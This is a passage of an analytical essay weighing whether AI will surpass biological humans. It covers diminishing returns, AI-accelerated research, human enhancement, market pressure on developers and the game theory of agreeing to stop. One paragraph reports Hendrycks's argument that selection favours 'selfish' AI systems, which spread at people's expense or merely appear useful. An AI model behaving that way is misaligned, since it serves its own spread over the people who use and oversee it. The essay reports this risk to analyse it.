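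Games suit machines unusually well because each game ends in a clear result and a program can play millions of them. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews evidence that human experts depend on feedback too. Weather forecasters, accountants and chess masters perform well, while clinical psychologists, stockbrokers and parole officers perform badly. In some fields with poor feedback, experienced people do little better than novices. AI would also struggle to learn work that gives poor feedback, but it would have a lower human standard to beat.

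### How much room there is above people

One could also deny the extension premise by claiming that people are already about as intelligent as anything could be. Chalmers sees little reason to believe this, and thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only recently come close to an upper limit. The physical differences between brains and computers support his view. The speeds in the table come from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the entries on human memory and copying come from Branwen. The rest are standard figures.

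| | Human brain | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | Up to about 120 metres a second | Up to 300 million metres a second, using light |
| Switching rate | At most about 200 times a second | About 2 billion times a second |
| Size | About 1.4 kilograms, inside a skull | From one chip to a warehouse |
| Power | About 20 watts | 700 watts for one Nvidia H100 chip |
| Short-term memory | 3 to 7 digits, repeated backwards | Billions of digits, recalled exactly |
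| Copying an expert | Fifteen years or more of training | Copying a file |

These figures don't measure intelligence, since an old laptop switches far faster than any neuron but is less intelligent than a person. They do show that evolution worked within limits that engineers can avoid. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and the brain has to run on energy from food, whereas a one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains.

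The brain's great advantage is its energy efficiency, but physics allows machines to be more efficient still. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain's twenty watts is therefore enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If the connections between a brain's neurons pass on 10¹⁵ signals a second, which is a generous estimate, that is several million erasures for each signal.

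A critic might grant that greater intelligence is possible but deny that people can reach it. One reason could be that minds like ours sit on a local peak, where every small change to the design makes it worse. Chalmers answers that a mind can vary in so many ways that a path upwards is likely, and that designers can also jump to a different design. Another reason could be that human designers are just clever enough to match their own intelligence but not to exceed it. That would be a strange coincidence, and programmers already lose at chess to their own programs, which is a small counterexample.

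Unpredictability is a more serious limit. If the errors in a weather forecast double every day, forecasting ten days further ahead with the same accuracy takes measurements about a thousand times more precise. Sotala accepts that such limits are real and may reduce AI's advantage, but points out that people may still be far from reaching them. Where people are near them, as in calling a fair coin toss, AI can only tie. If many of the tasks people care about were like that, AI might never be better than people at nearly all of them, even though people would not be better than AI at any.

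### When each gain is smaller than the last

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in detail in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that progress will slow. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but research productivity fell eighteenfold, so they had to spend vastly more to keep up that pace.

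He adds that one bottleneck is enough to slow a whole process. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a computation without limit and can't speed up the rest, the whole computation runs at most ten times faster. Physical limits will also interfere, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Fast growth often ends for such reasons. For example, a well-known model from 1960 extrapolated from past growth to project that the world's population would become infinite in 2026.

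Thorstad also doubts that more computing power brings proportionately more intelligence. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance. Language models show a similar pattern. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, fell roughly as the 0.05 power of the computation used in training. Ten times the computation cut the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss would take about a million times the computation.

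These are good reasons to doubt the intelligence explosion he is arguing against, which would produce a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. But he allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge", and surpassing people may need no more than that. A linear gain will pass any fixed level if it continues for long enough. It can also matter more than the word "linear" suggests, since a steady rise in Elo rating multiplies a player's advantage by ten with every 400 points.

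In Chalmers's example, the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5, 2.5 and so on. A series that starts level with the most able human, at 1, levels off at about 1.214, ahead of every person. If it starts at 0.8, it levels off at about 0.97 and no machine catches up. With this rate of shrinkage, the first machine has to start above about 0.82 for a later one to overtake the most able human. Diminishing returns therefore defeat the argument only if they set in early enough. They might do so for some abilities and not for others, more plausibly for the judgement that AI systems lacked in Epoch AI's tests than for coding.

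Shrinking gains do not always lead to a ceiling, either. If the first generation gained 10 per cent and later ones gained a half, a third, a quarter and so on of that amount, the level would grow without limit, though it would take about 620 generations to double. A critic has to show both that returns shrink and how quickly they do.

### Problems that grow faster than intelligence

The complexity objection gives a reason returns might shrink very quickly. Suppose a salesman wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, and a computer that checked them one by one would need to be 420 times faster to handle 22 cities in the same time. If most problems that matter are like this, a far more intelligent machine would solve only slightly larger ones, gain only slightly more from doing so and make little difference to the world.

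Branwen disputes each step. The frightening figures usually apply to methods that guarantee a perfect answer in the worst case. Real problems are often easier, and a nearly perfect answer is usually enough. Programs have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible. Complexity theory also doesn't measure differences between two solvers facing the same problem. People find these problems hard too, so a machine needs only better shortcuts than theirs to surpass them. Slight advantages can also have large effects, as when a runner wins a race by a fraction of a second.

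The writer Ramez Naam applied the objection to the design of minds. He argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new one only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Branwen replies that the AI could do better by copying itself, and that the calculation assumes a fixed amount of computing power. Naam's example also doesn't count against the extension premise, because the AI has already surpassed its builders before the difficulty arises.

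These replies don't show how far AI can go. Branwen concludes only that complexity theory is too general to reveal much about what people or machines can do, and that deriving a limit from it would require a far more detailed analysis.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems that help to find improvements may offset the growing difficulty of finding them. The evidence from two leading companies conflicts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Yet Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab,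 later called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026).

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying the same question at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted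 most of the evidence METR had found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), saying it could help other developers.

Even the optimistic reading of these results shows diminishing returns. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much help researchers would need to double the pace of progress. Suppose that extra computation and better methods used to contribute equally. If computation grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments, and if these matter equally, tripling the rate takes nine (3²) times as much work. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate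 is that doubling the pace would currently take ten times as much work.

Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A single doubling, measured with this much uncertainty, is weak evidence for such an explosion, but the extension premise doesn't require one. If Google's finding is more typical, people are still the ones improving AI, and they are still succeeding.

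### Better biological humans

Whether AI surpasses biological humans also depends on how able biological humans become. Chalmers leaves this question out by fixing the human baseline at current standards. It does arise for the five-premise argument, because a person with edited genes still counts as a biological human. A few such people could raise the standard for AI, which has to beat the most able humans.

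In embryo selection, a clinic creates several embryos from one couple, a laboratory reads their DNA, and the parents choose the embryo with the highest predicted score. In a 2014 paper, Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the genetic differences among a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing it with perfect prediction would add 11.5 points. Choosing the best of a hundred would add 18.8 points, less than twice the gain from ten times as many embryos.

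Real predictions are far from perfect. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the top-scoring embryo would gain about 2.5 IQ points. Companies already sell the service, and The Guardian reported in 2024 that one, Heliospect Genomics, was promising more than six.

The slowness of embryo selection is a greater problem than the size of its gains. A child selected today will need twenty years or more to begin a career in research, while AI developers release new models several times a year. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that selecting the best of ten embryos in each of five successive generations would add less than 65 IQ points. At 25 years per generation, that would take more than a century. Making eggs and sperm from embryos' stem cells could shorten the process, because nobody would have to grow up between rounds of selection. Researchers have bred mice from eggs made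 from stem cells, but as of 2025 nobody had made usable human eggs this way.

Gene editing could in principle go further, because it isn't restricted to the variants a couple happens to have. But many variants matter, and each has a small effect. In 2018 James Lee and colleagues identified 1,271 variants associated with years of schooling, and the typical one was associated with less than two extra weeks. A large gain would therefore take hundreds of accurate edits, and researchers would first have to establish which variants cause the difference and what else they affect. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, had targeted a single gene to protect them from HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

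Nobody knows how able a person with hundreds of favourable edits would be, and such a person might far exceed anyone who has lived. But they would still think with slow neurons in a brain of roughly the usual size. Chalmers expects brain-based systems to fall behind eventually because of limits on their speed and architecture. Enhancement would raise the human level that AI has to match, but enhanced researchers could also work on AI and speed up its progress. Selection and editing could therefore keep biological humans level with AI only if AI progress became very slow or stopped.

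### Implants and emulated brains

Brain implants could improve faster, because engineers can redesign them without waiting for a generation to grow up. So far they mostly restore abilities that people have lost. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues used one to turn a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. The company Neuralink first implanted its device in a person in January 2024, and he used it to move a computer cursor by thought. No implant has yet made a healthy person cleverer, so there is no good basis for estimating how much implants could raise intelligence.

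A faster connection between brain and computer might not help much. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argued in 2024 that people think and act at only about 10 bits a second, although their senses take in about a billion. If they are right, the brain itself is the slow part, and an implant would have to take over some of the thinking to make a large difference.

Someone whose implant did so would no longer be a biological human in the relevant sense. Chalmers likewise counts systems with non-biological components as artificial, so a sufficiently intelligent person with an implant would count as AI+. Such people might be glad of the change and regard themselves as fully human, but their implants would not enable unaugmented people to keep up with AI.

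An emulated brain has no biological part. It would start with no more ability than the person it copied, but it could run faster as hardware improved, and its owners could make thousands of copies. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram does not include everything that affects how neurons behave. If people eventually emulate a human brain and improve it until it outperforms every living person, AI will have surpassed biological humans.

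## How market pressure raises AI capability

Even if engineers can push AI past the human level, they may not do it, because the work is expensive and somebody has to pay for it. Under the pressure premise, competition for profit and power keeps developers going. Rivalry between states is part of this, but it matters mainly for whether governments could stop AI development. The commercial mechanism has four links:

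1. Buyers pay more for more capable systems.
2. Developers spend the revenue, and the investment it attracts, on computing power and research.
3. Computing power and research make the next systems more capable.
4. A developer that stops improving its systems loses customers and staff to rivals.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published detailed accounts in October 2026 because it was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that its quarterly revenue grew from $376 million at the start of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, its spending on computing fell from $2.51 to $0.48 per dollar of revenue. Investors had been paying for most of the computing, but by the second quarter of 2026 revenue from customers more than covered it.

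Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives the next quarter's results from an updated filing.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
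| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin leaves out payments to staff in shares and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on computing power bought under short-term contracts, which costs much more than power bought years ahead. Its net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of this was an accounting charge on notes that some investors hold and that convert into Anthropic shares. When investors value the company more highly, the notes become more valuable, and Anthropic records the increase as a loss.

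Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this is due within 12 months. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so the whole commitment equals about 13 years of revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments outside that total. These contracts make sense only if sales keep growing quickly, which gives Anthropic another reason to keep improving its models.

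The financial accounts are good evidence that revenue and investment pay for computing power. They are weaker evidence that this spending makes models more capable, because the data centres that train new models also run existing ones for customers.

### Whether customers follow quality

A company can increase its revenue by advertising or entering new countries, so rising revenue doesn't prove that buyers are paying for capability. What happens when one developer's models fall behind is better evidence.

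Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that in April 2026 Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time. Its growth then slowed sharply over the summer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. Users disliked several new versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He mentions that some people blame the season instead. This is one commentator's explanation of a single quarter, and revenue still grew by almost half in that quarter, so it shows at most that customers respond to quality at the margin.

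There is less evidence about staff. Researchers may well prefer an employer with the best models and the most computing power, but some would presumably rather work for one that slowed down for safety. No leading developer has tried stopping, so nobody knows how quickly customers or staff would leave one that did.

Anthropic itself seems to expect the penalty to be severe. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, that it expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails, and that it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Companies have legal reasons to list every danger to their business in such a filing, so the warning isn't a neutral forecast, but it does indicate how the company's leaders see their position.

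### How much capability the money buys

Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly with the logarithm of training computation. Spending more on computation therefore raises capability, but steady progress from computation alone requires exponentially growing budgets.

Better methods also contribute. Ho and colleagues estimate that they cut the computation needed for a given level of capability sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer that used the same amount of computation as last year would get the benefit of six times as much, and one that doubled its computation would get the benefit of twelve times as much. Because capability grows with the logarithm of computation, doubling would make the year's gain log 12/log 6, or about 1.4, times as large as it would be from better methods alone. Using ten times as much computation would make it about 2.3 times as large.

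These figures suggest that money speeds up progress but doesn't fully determine it. At the low end of Ho and colleagues' range, though, methods add nothing, so all the progress would come from computation. Methods also cost money, since researchers need salaries and computing power for experiments.

Some of that computing power now runs models that do the research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage of the filing in which Anthropic says its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly perform its research. This strengthens the third link, because a company can turn money into research by running more copies of a model instead of hiring more people.

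### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks gave an early general account of how competition shapes AI. He argued that natural selection does not depend on biology and requires only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin had formulated: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others.

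AI systems meet all three conditions. Developers build many different systems, reuse designs and training data from earlier ones, and copy whatever succeeds. In Hendrycks's scenario, companies and countries that resist the trend "will simply be outcompeted", while those that go along with it gain influence. He gives web browsers as an example from outside AI. Microsoft made Internet Explorer hard to avoid, but users still moved to better browsers such as Google's Chrome. Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

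Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes under selection:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a variant's level of the trait, w is the factor by which its numbers grow, and a bar marks an average. The first term is the change in the average caused by better variants spreading, and the second is the change caused by differences between one version and the next. Suppose two AI models are equally popular, with capabilities of 100 and 120 on some scale. Over a year, use of the better model doubles and use of the other stays the same. The average capability of the models in use rises from 110 to about 113.3, and the first term accounts for the whole increase. If the weaker model then disappeared, the average would rise to 120 and stop there.

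Selection among existing models can therefore never raise capability above that of the best one. Any further rise has to come from the second term, that is, from improvements that developers find. Competition gives them a reason to look, but the extension premise concerns whether there are any improvements to find.

Hendrycks was also arguing for a different conclusion, that selection will favour selfish AI systems, meaning ones that spread at people's expense. Capability helps a system to spread, but he points out that being cheap or merely appearing useful does too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates his argument and connects the two conclusions by counting an AI as selfish if it helps people to build more intelligent but less interpretable systems. Even so, selection favours whatever spreads best under current conditions, so greater general ability will win only if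 buyers reward it.

### Why demand need not stop at the human level

Reliability is one reason to expect that buyers will still want better machines once a machine does a job as well as a person. Suppose a job has 100 steps and is worth $10,000 if every step succeeds, but nothing otherwise. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes the job with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so its work is worth about $3,660 on average. At 99.9 per cent per step, the average is about $9,050, so an improvement of less than one percentage point per step adds almost $5,400 per job.

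If a skilled person gets each step right 99.5 per cent of the time, their work is worth about $6,060 on average. A buyer whose system matched that person would still gain about $3,000 if its per-step accuracy rose to 99.9 per cent.

The gains shrink as the system approaches perfection. Raising its per-step reliability from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent adds only about $850, but it also makes longer jobs practical. The chance of completing a 1,000-step job rises from 37 to 90 per cent.

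The example assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them. Goldfeder and colleagues cite a lecture in which LeCun used the same formula, (1 − e)ⁿ for n steps with an error rate of e, to argue that language models' errors multiply over long outputs. In practice, workers check their work. A check that corrects nine out of ten mistakes raises reliability from 99 per cent to 99.9 per cent, so a buyer might combine a mediocre model with good checking. But developers can sell the checking too, and the AI systems in Epoch AI's tests lacked, among other abilities, the ability to notice their own mistakes.

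Buyers who compete with each other also have a reason to want AI that is better than human-level. In a lawsuit, a financial market or a cyberattack, an AI system's value depends on how it compares with the other side's. Once both sides have human-level systems, neither has an advantage, so each would pay for a better one. Buyers would also pay for work that no person can do, such as curing a disease that no researcher has been able to cure.

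Demand for better AI will stop in some markets. When a program transcribes clear speech almost perfectly, few customers will pay for a better one. Buyers may also be unable to tell excellent work from work that only looks excellent, in which case the market rewards appearances. This is most likely where experts disagree about quality and results take decades to appear.

### Cheap models that are good enough

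Markets reward usefulness per dollar, and they reward general intelligence only to the extent that it is useful. A buyer should choose the better of two models only if its extra accuracy is worth more than its extra cost, or V(p₂ − p₁) > c₂ − c₁, where V is the value of a correct answer, p₁ and p₂ are the weaker and better models' chances of giving one, and c₁ and c₂ are their costs.

Suppose a cheap model answers 95 per cent of customers' questions correctly and costs one cent per question, while an expensive model answers 97 per cent correctly and costs 20 cents. The expensive model costs 19 cents more per question and is right two percentage points more often, so it is worth buying only if a correct answer is worth more than $9.50. A sock shop will choose the cheap model, but a hospital might choose the expensive one.

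Some companies already make this calculation. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. Matt Rogers, head of the company Mill, told Axios that some freely available models were just as good "without the price tag", and called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".

Cheap models force prices down and take away revenue that could have paid for better ones. Nolan reports that Anthropic estimated that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Higher usage more than made up for the loss. Cheap models also give the leading developers a reason to move towards harder work, where being right is worth more and a cheap model isn't good enough. The pressure premise could fail if the market for this harder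 work is too small to pay for the next advance.

### Specialised systems against general ones

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that competition favours specialists, because buyers will neglect models that are too costly or not accurate enough for the job they need done. An animal that can live in many environments rarely has the ideal traits for any one of them. They expect the same of AI, because a system that uses all its capacity for one task can usually do it better than a system that must also handle unrelated ones. Their main example is AlphaFold, which made large gains in predicting the structure of proteins because its designers built and trained it for that purpose. They accept the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that use more computation tend to beat methods based on human knowledge of a subject. They say researchers may need to know less about proteins in future, but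 a system for folding proteins will still do better if it specialises in them.

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. That average includes vast numbers of problems with no pattern, which nobody pays to have solved. Paid jobs have a lot in common. A lawyer, an engineer and a nurse all have to read instructions, follow an argument and plan ahead. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they compete for capacity.

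One general model may be cheaper than many narrow ones. Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to build and handles 1,000 kinds of job, while a specialist for each job costs $10 million, or $10 billion for the full set. If each specialist is smaller and saves one cent per use, it recovers its cost after a billion uses. Specialists would then make economic sense for the most common jobs, and the general model would handle the rare ones. A specialist might also be worth building for a rare job if its greater accuracy were valuable enough, as it is in designing drugs.

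This division would support the claim that AI will surpass people in general intelligence, since that requires breadth and most kinds of work are too rare to justify their own specialist model. Developers can also make specialist models by training a general model further, in which case demand for specialists helps fund general models. Parekh credits Anthropic's growth to Claude Code, which writes software, and Claude Cowork, which does office work. Both products serve particular markets and run on Anthropic's general models.

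Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that leading models are collections of specialists. Many of these models send each piece of work to a small part of the network, which Goldfeder and colleagues see as an admission that specialisation works. They may be right about the engineering, but the customer still buys one system that does many jobs. Specialisation would count against the pressure premise only if developers stopped trying to cover most kinds of work.

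### Imitation by rivals

Copying spreads good designs, as Hendrycks says, but it also reduces the reward for inventing them. Suppose a new model costs $10 billion to develop and earns an extra $2 billion a month until rivals match it. A six-month lead would bring in $12 billion and make the model worth building, but a four-month lead would bring in only $8 billion, and the developer would lose money. If copying became fast enough, every developer might prefer to wait for somebody else to go first.

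Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting and that no single company is likely to take the whole market. So far, short leads seem to have made developers hurry. A developer that stops improving its models loses its advantage to imitators and then has to compete on price alone. Developers can wait and copy others only while somebody else keeps advancing, and a company with unusually cheap computing power, or a government willing to pay, might still choose to lead. Imitation could therefore slow progress at the frontier considerably, but it would stop progress only if nobody could profit from even a short lead and nobody had another motive.

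### Investors losing patience

Developers that spend more than they earn depend on investors, who can change their minds. In late October 2026, fears about AI spending helped wipe $1 trillion from the value of the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Five technology companies were on course to spend up to $828 billion on infrastructure that year. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 13 per cent after it reported $51.4 billion of capital spending and negative free cash flow, meaning it spent more cash than its business brought in (Subhani, 2026, *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising*).

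Investors were evidently still willing to fund AI, though they were nervous about its cost. *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all signalled that they would keep spending on data centres and chips. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial sale of shares in history, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). Its shares ended their first day 17 per cent above the sale price, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

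A worse fall in confidence could slow progress for years, and would especially hurt companies that had signed long contracts for computing power expecting rapid growth. But developers would keep what they had learned, and others might be able to buy chips and data centres cheaply. AI research lost much of its funding in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, and recovered both times. It might not recover from another slump, but a slump would keep AI from surpassing humans only if investment never recovered.

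### Stopping alone and stopping together

A company can resist market pressure in some of its decisions. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Nolan reports that the company had refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic gave up an important customer and still increased its revenue more than tenfold over the year. It restricted how customers could use its models, but it kept making them more capable.

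Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' profits against the public benefit, and a voting structure that gives a company controlled by the co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. Outside shareholders could not easily force Anthropic to keep competing to build more capable AI. Yet Anthropic continues to develop its technology, while warning in the same filing that it could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its leaders may believe that they can make AI safer by remaining among the leading developers, or they may feel unable to stop. Either way, stopping alone looks pointless because customers would buy from a rival instead.

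If every developer stopped at once, none would lose customers to a more advanced rival. They would still give up the revenue that better systems could have earned, and those with large computing contracts might struggle to pay what they owe. Competition therefore explains why a developer is unlikely to stop alone. It does not rule out an agreement to stop together, but it would strongly tempt each developer to break one.

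## Whether anything could stop the rise

Competition makes it unlikely that one developer will stop alone. The no-defeater premise is much stronger, since it requires that no accident, shortage, law or change of mind will ever stop all developers for good. Chalmers divided defeaters into bad circumstances and missing or contrary motives, and thought motives were more likely to stop AI. Either kind could take effect before AI matches people, between matching and surpassing them, or later, on the way to superintelligence. Only the first two stages matter here, because by the third AI would already have surpassed people. His suggestion that a superhuman system might see no benefit in creating a successor, for example, concerns the third stage.

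### Disasters and shortages

A disaster would refute the argument only if it ended AI development permanently, which would take human extinction or a collapse from which nobody recovers. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced chips, so a war over Taiwan could set AI back by years, but other countries would build factories of their own. A nuclear war might destroy power grids, chip plants and universities, and survivors might need centuries to rebuild them. If they did rebuild an industrial economy, they would probably want computers again.

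The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested in his commentary that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might destroy humanity before AI gets that far. Chalmers answered "Perhaps so, perhaps not", and limited his conclusion to what would happen without defeaters. Nobody can reliably estimate the risk, but it isn't zero, and AI may add to it, since a system could help someone design a lethal virus while still being far worse than people at most other work.

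Shortages are easier to measure. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026) reports that slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are limiting growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can support, and companies will not build them all.

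These are limits on speed. The projected total is about 3 per cent of the electricity the world now generates, and companies can add power stations and factories within years. A shortage would be a permanent barrier only if nobody could expand the supply of the resource, replace it or use it more efficiently. Chalmers observed that most feedback loops in nature eventually run short of some resource, but he expected foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of superhuman AI. Shortages could still help stop the rise by making each advance cost more than it earns.

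### The race as a game

Developers could decide to stop without a catastrophe or a physical limit, so motives are the more serious threat to the argument. The usual reply is that such a decision would not last, because many companies and states can develop AI and each gains if it alone continues. A game with two developers, A and B, illustrates this reasoning. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

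| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B stops, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 1 by stopping. Continuing is better for A whatever B does, and B is in the same position. So both continue and get 2, although both would get 3 if they stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Extra players make agreement harder. If each of ten developers has an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping a promise to stop for a year, the chance that all ten keep it is only about 60 per cent.

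If inspectors have a probability p of catching a developer who continues, and the penalty is F, the expected penalty for continuing is pF. With a three-in-four chance of detection and a penalty of 2, the expected penalty is 1.5, which changes the payoffs in the table.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| A continues | 2.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Stopping is now better for each developer, whatever the other does. Continuing always gained one point in the original table, so the agreement holds whenever the expected penalty, pF, is more than 1. If inspectors catch only two violators in five, the expected penalty falls to 0.8 and the race resumes, unless the penalty for those caught is raised.

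No court can reliably fine a powerful state, but rival states can punish each other by resuming AI development. Suppose two states play the game every year and value next year's payoff at 90 per cent of this year's. Both stop until one catches the other continuing, and after that both continue for ever. Keeping the agreement yields 3 a year, which is worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30, in total. Cheating yields 4 a year until the other side notices and 2 a year afterwards. If noticing takes k years, cheating is worth 40 − 20 × 0.9ᵏ, which is 22 if k is 1, 29.4 if k is 6 and 30.4 if k is 7. In this example, the agreement holds if cheating is noticed within six years, but only because the cheat's advantage ends when the other side resumes. If a few months of secret work could produce a lead that nobody could ever close, the threat to resume would not deter cheating.

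The payoffs may also be wrong. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace argued that people too readily assume AI is an arms race. Suppose that if either developer continues, the risk of disaster lowers each one's payoff by 1.5 on average. A developer who continues alone now gets 2.5 and the other gets −0.5, while if both continue they get 0.5 each. If B stops, A should stop too, since it gets 3 by stopping and 2.5 by continuing. If B continues, A should continue, since it gets 0.5 by continuing and −0.5 by stopping. Each will stop if it is confident that the other will, so they need good evidence about each other more than penalties. A developer who thinks its rival's progress is inevitable will continue, which helps make that belief true.

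### Whether the course of technology is already set

Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, defended a stronger kind of inevitability in its 2025 essay *The future of AI is already written*. The company's founders argue that physical constraints and economic incentives largely determine which technologies people develop and in what order, whatever anyone chooses. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago summarises their advice as "you can't beat them, so you might as well join them".

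The best historical evidence for this view is that several people often invent the same thing independently. Kelly (2010) quotes a list of six men who each claimed to have independently applied electricity to railways. If such cases are typical, he suggests, a rerun of history would produce much the same inventions in much the same order. Kelly also denies that any one AI will outperform people at everything they do. The two views are compatible, because technology could follow a fixed course that doesn't include superhuman AI.

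Independent invention shows that a technology rarely depends on one person. If one of the six inventors of the electric railway had given up, the other five could still have built it. But all six worked in societies that wanted faster transport, so their example can't show what would have happened if governments had agreed to forbid the technology. The evidence is also selective, because lists of independent inventors leave out technologies that people decided not to build. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that restraint has been more common than people suppose.

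Mechanize's critics attack different parts of the claim. The researcher Jan Kulveit objects that it ignores how large-scale agency could change. He argues that humanity coordinates badly now, but that a better coordinated civilisation could choose its path. Drago argues that people can steer technology by developing some kinds ahead of others. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. If he is right, the economic incentives that Mechanize treats as unavoidable result partly from laws.

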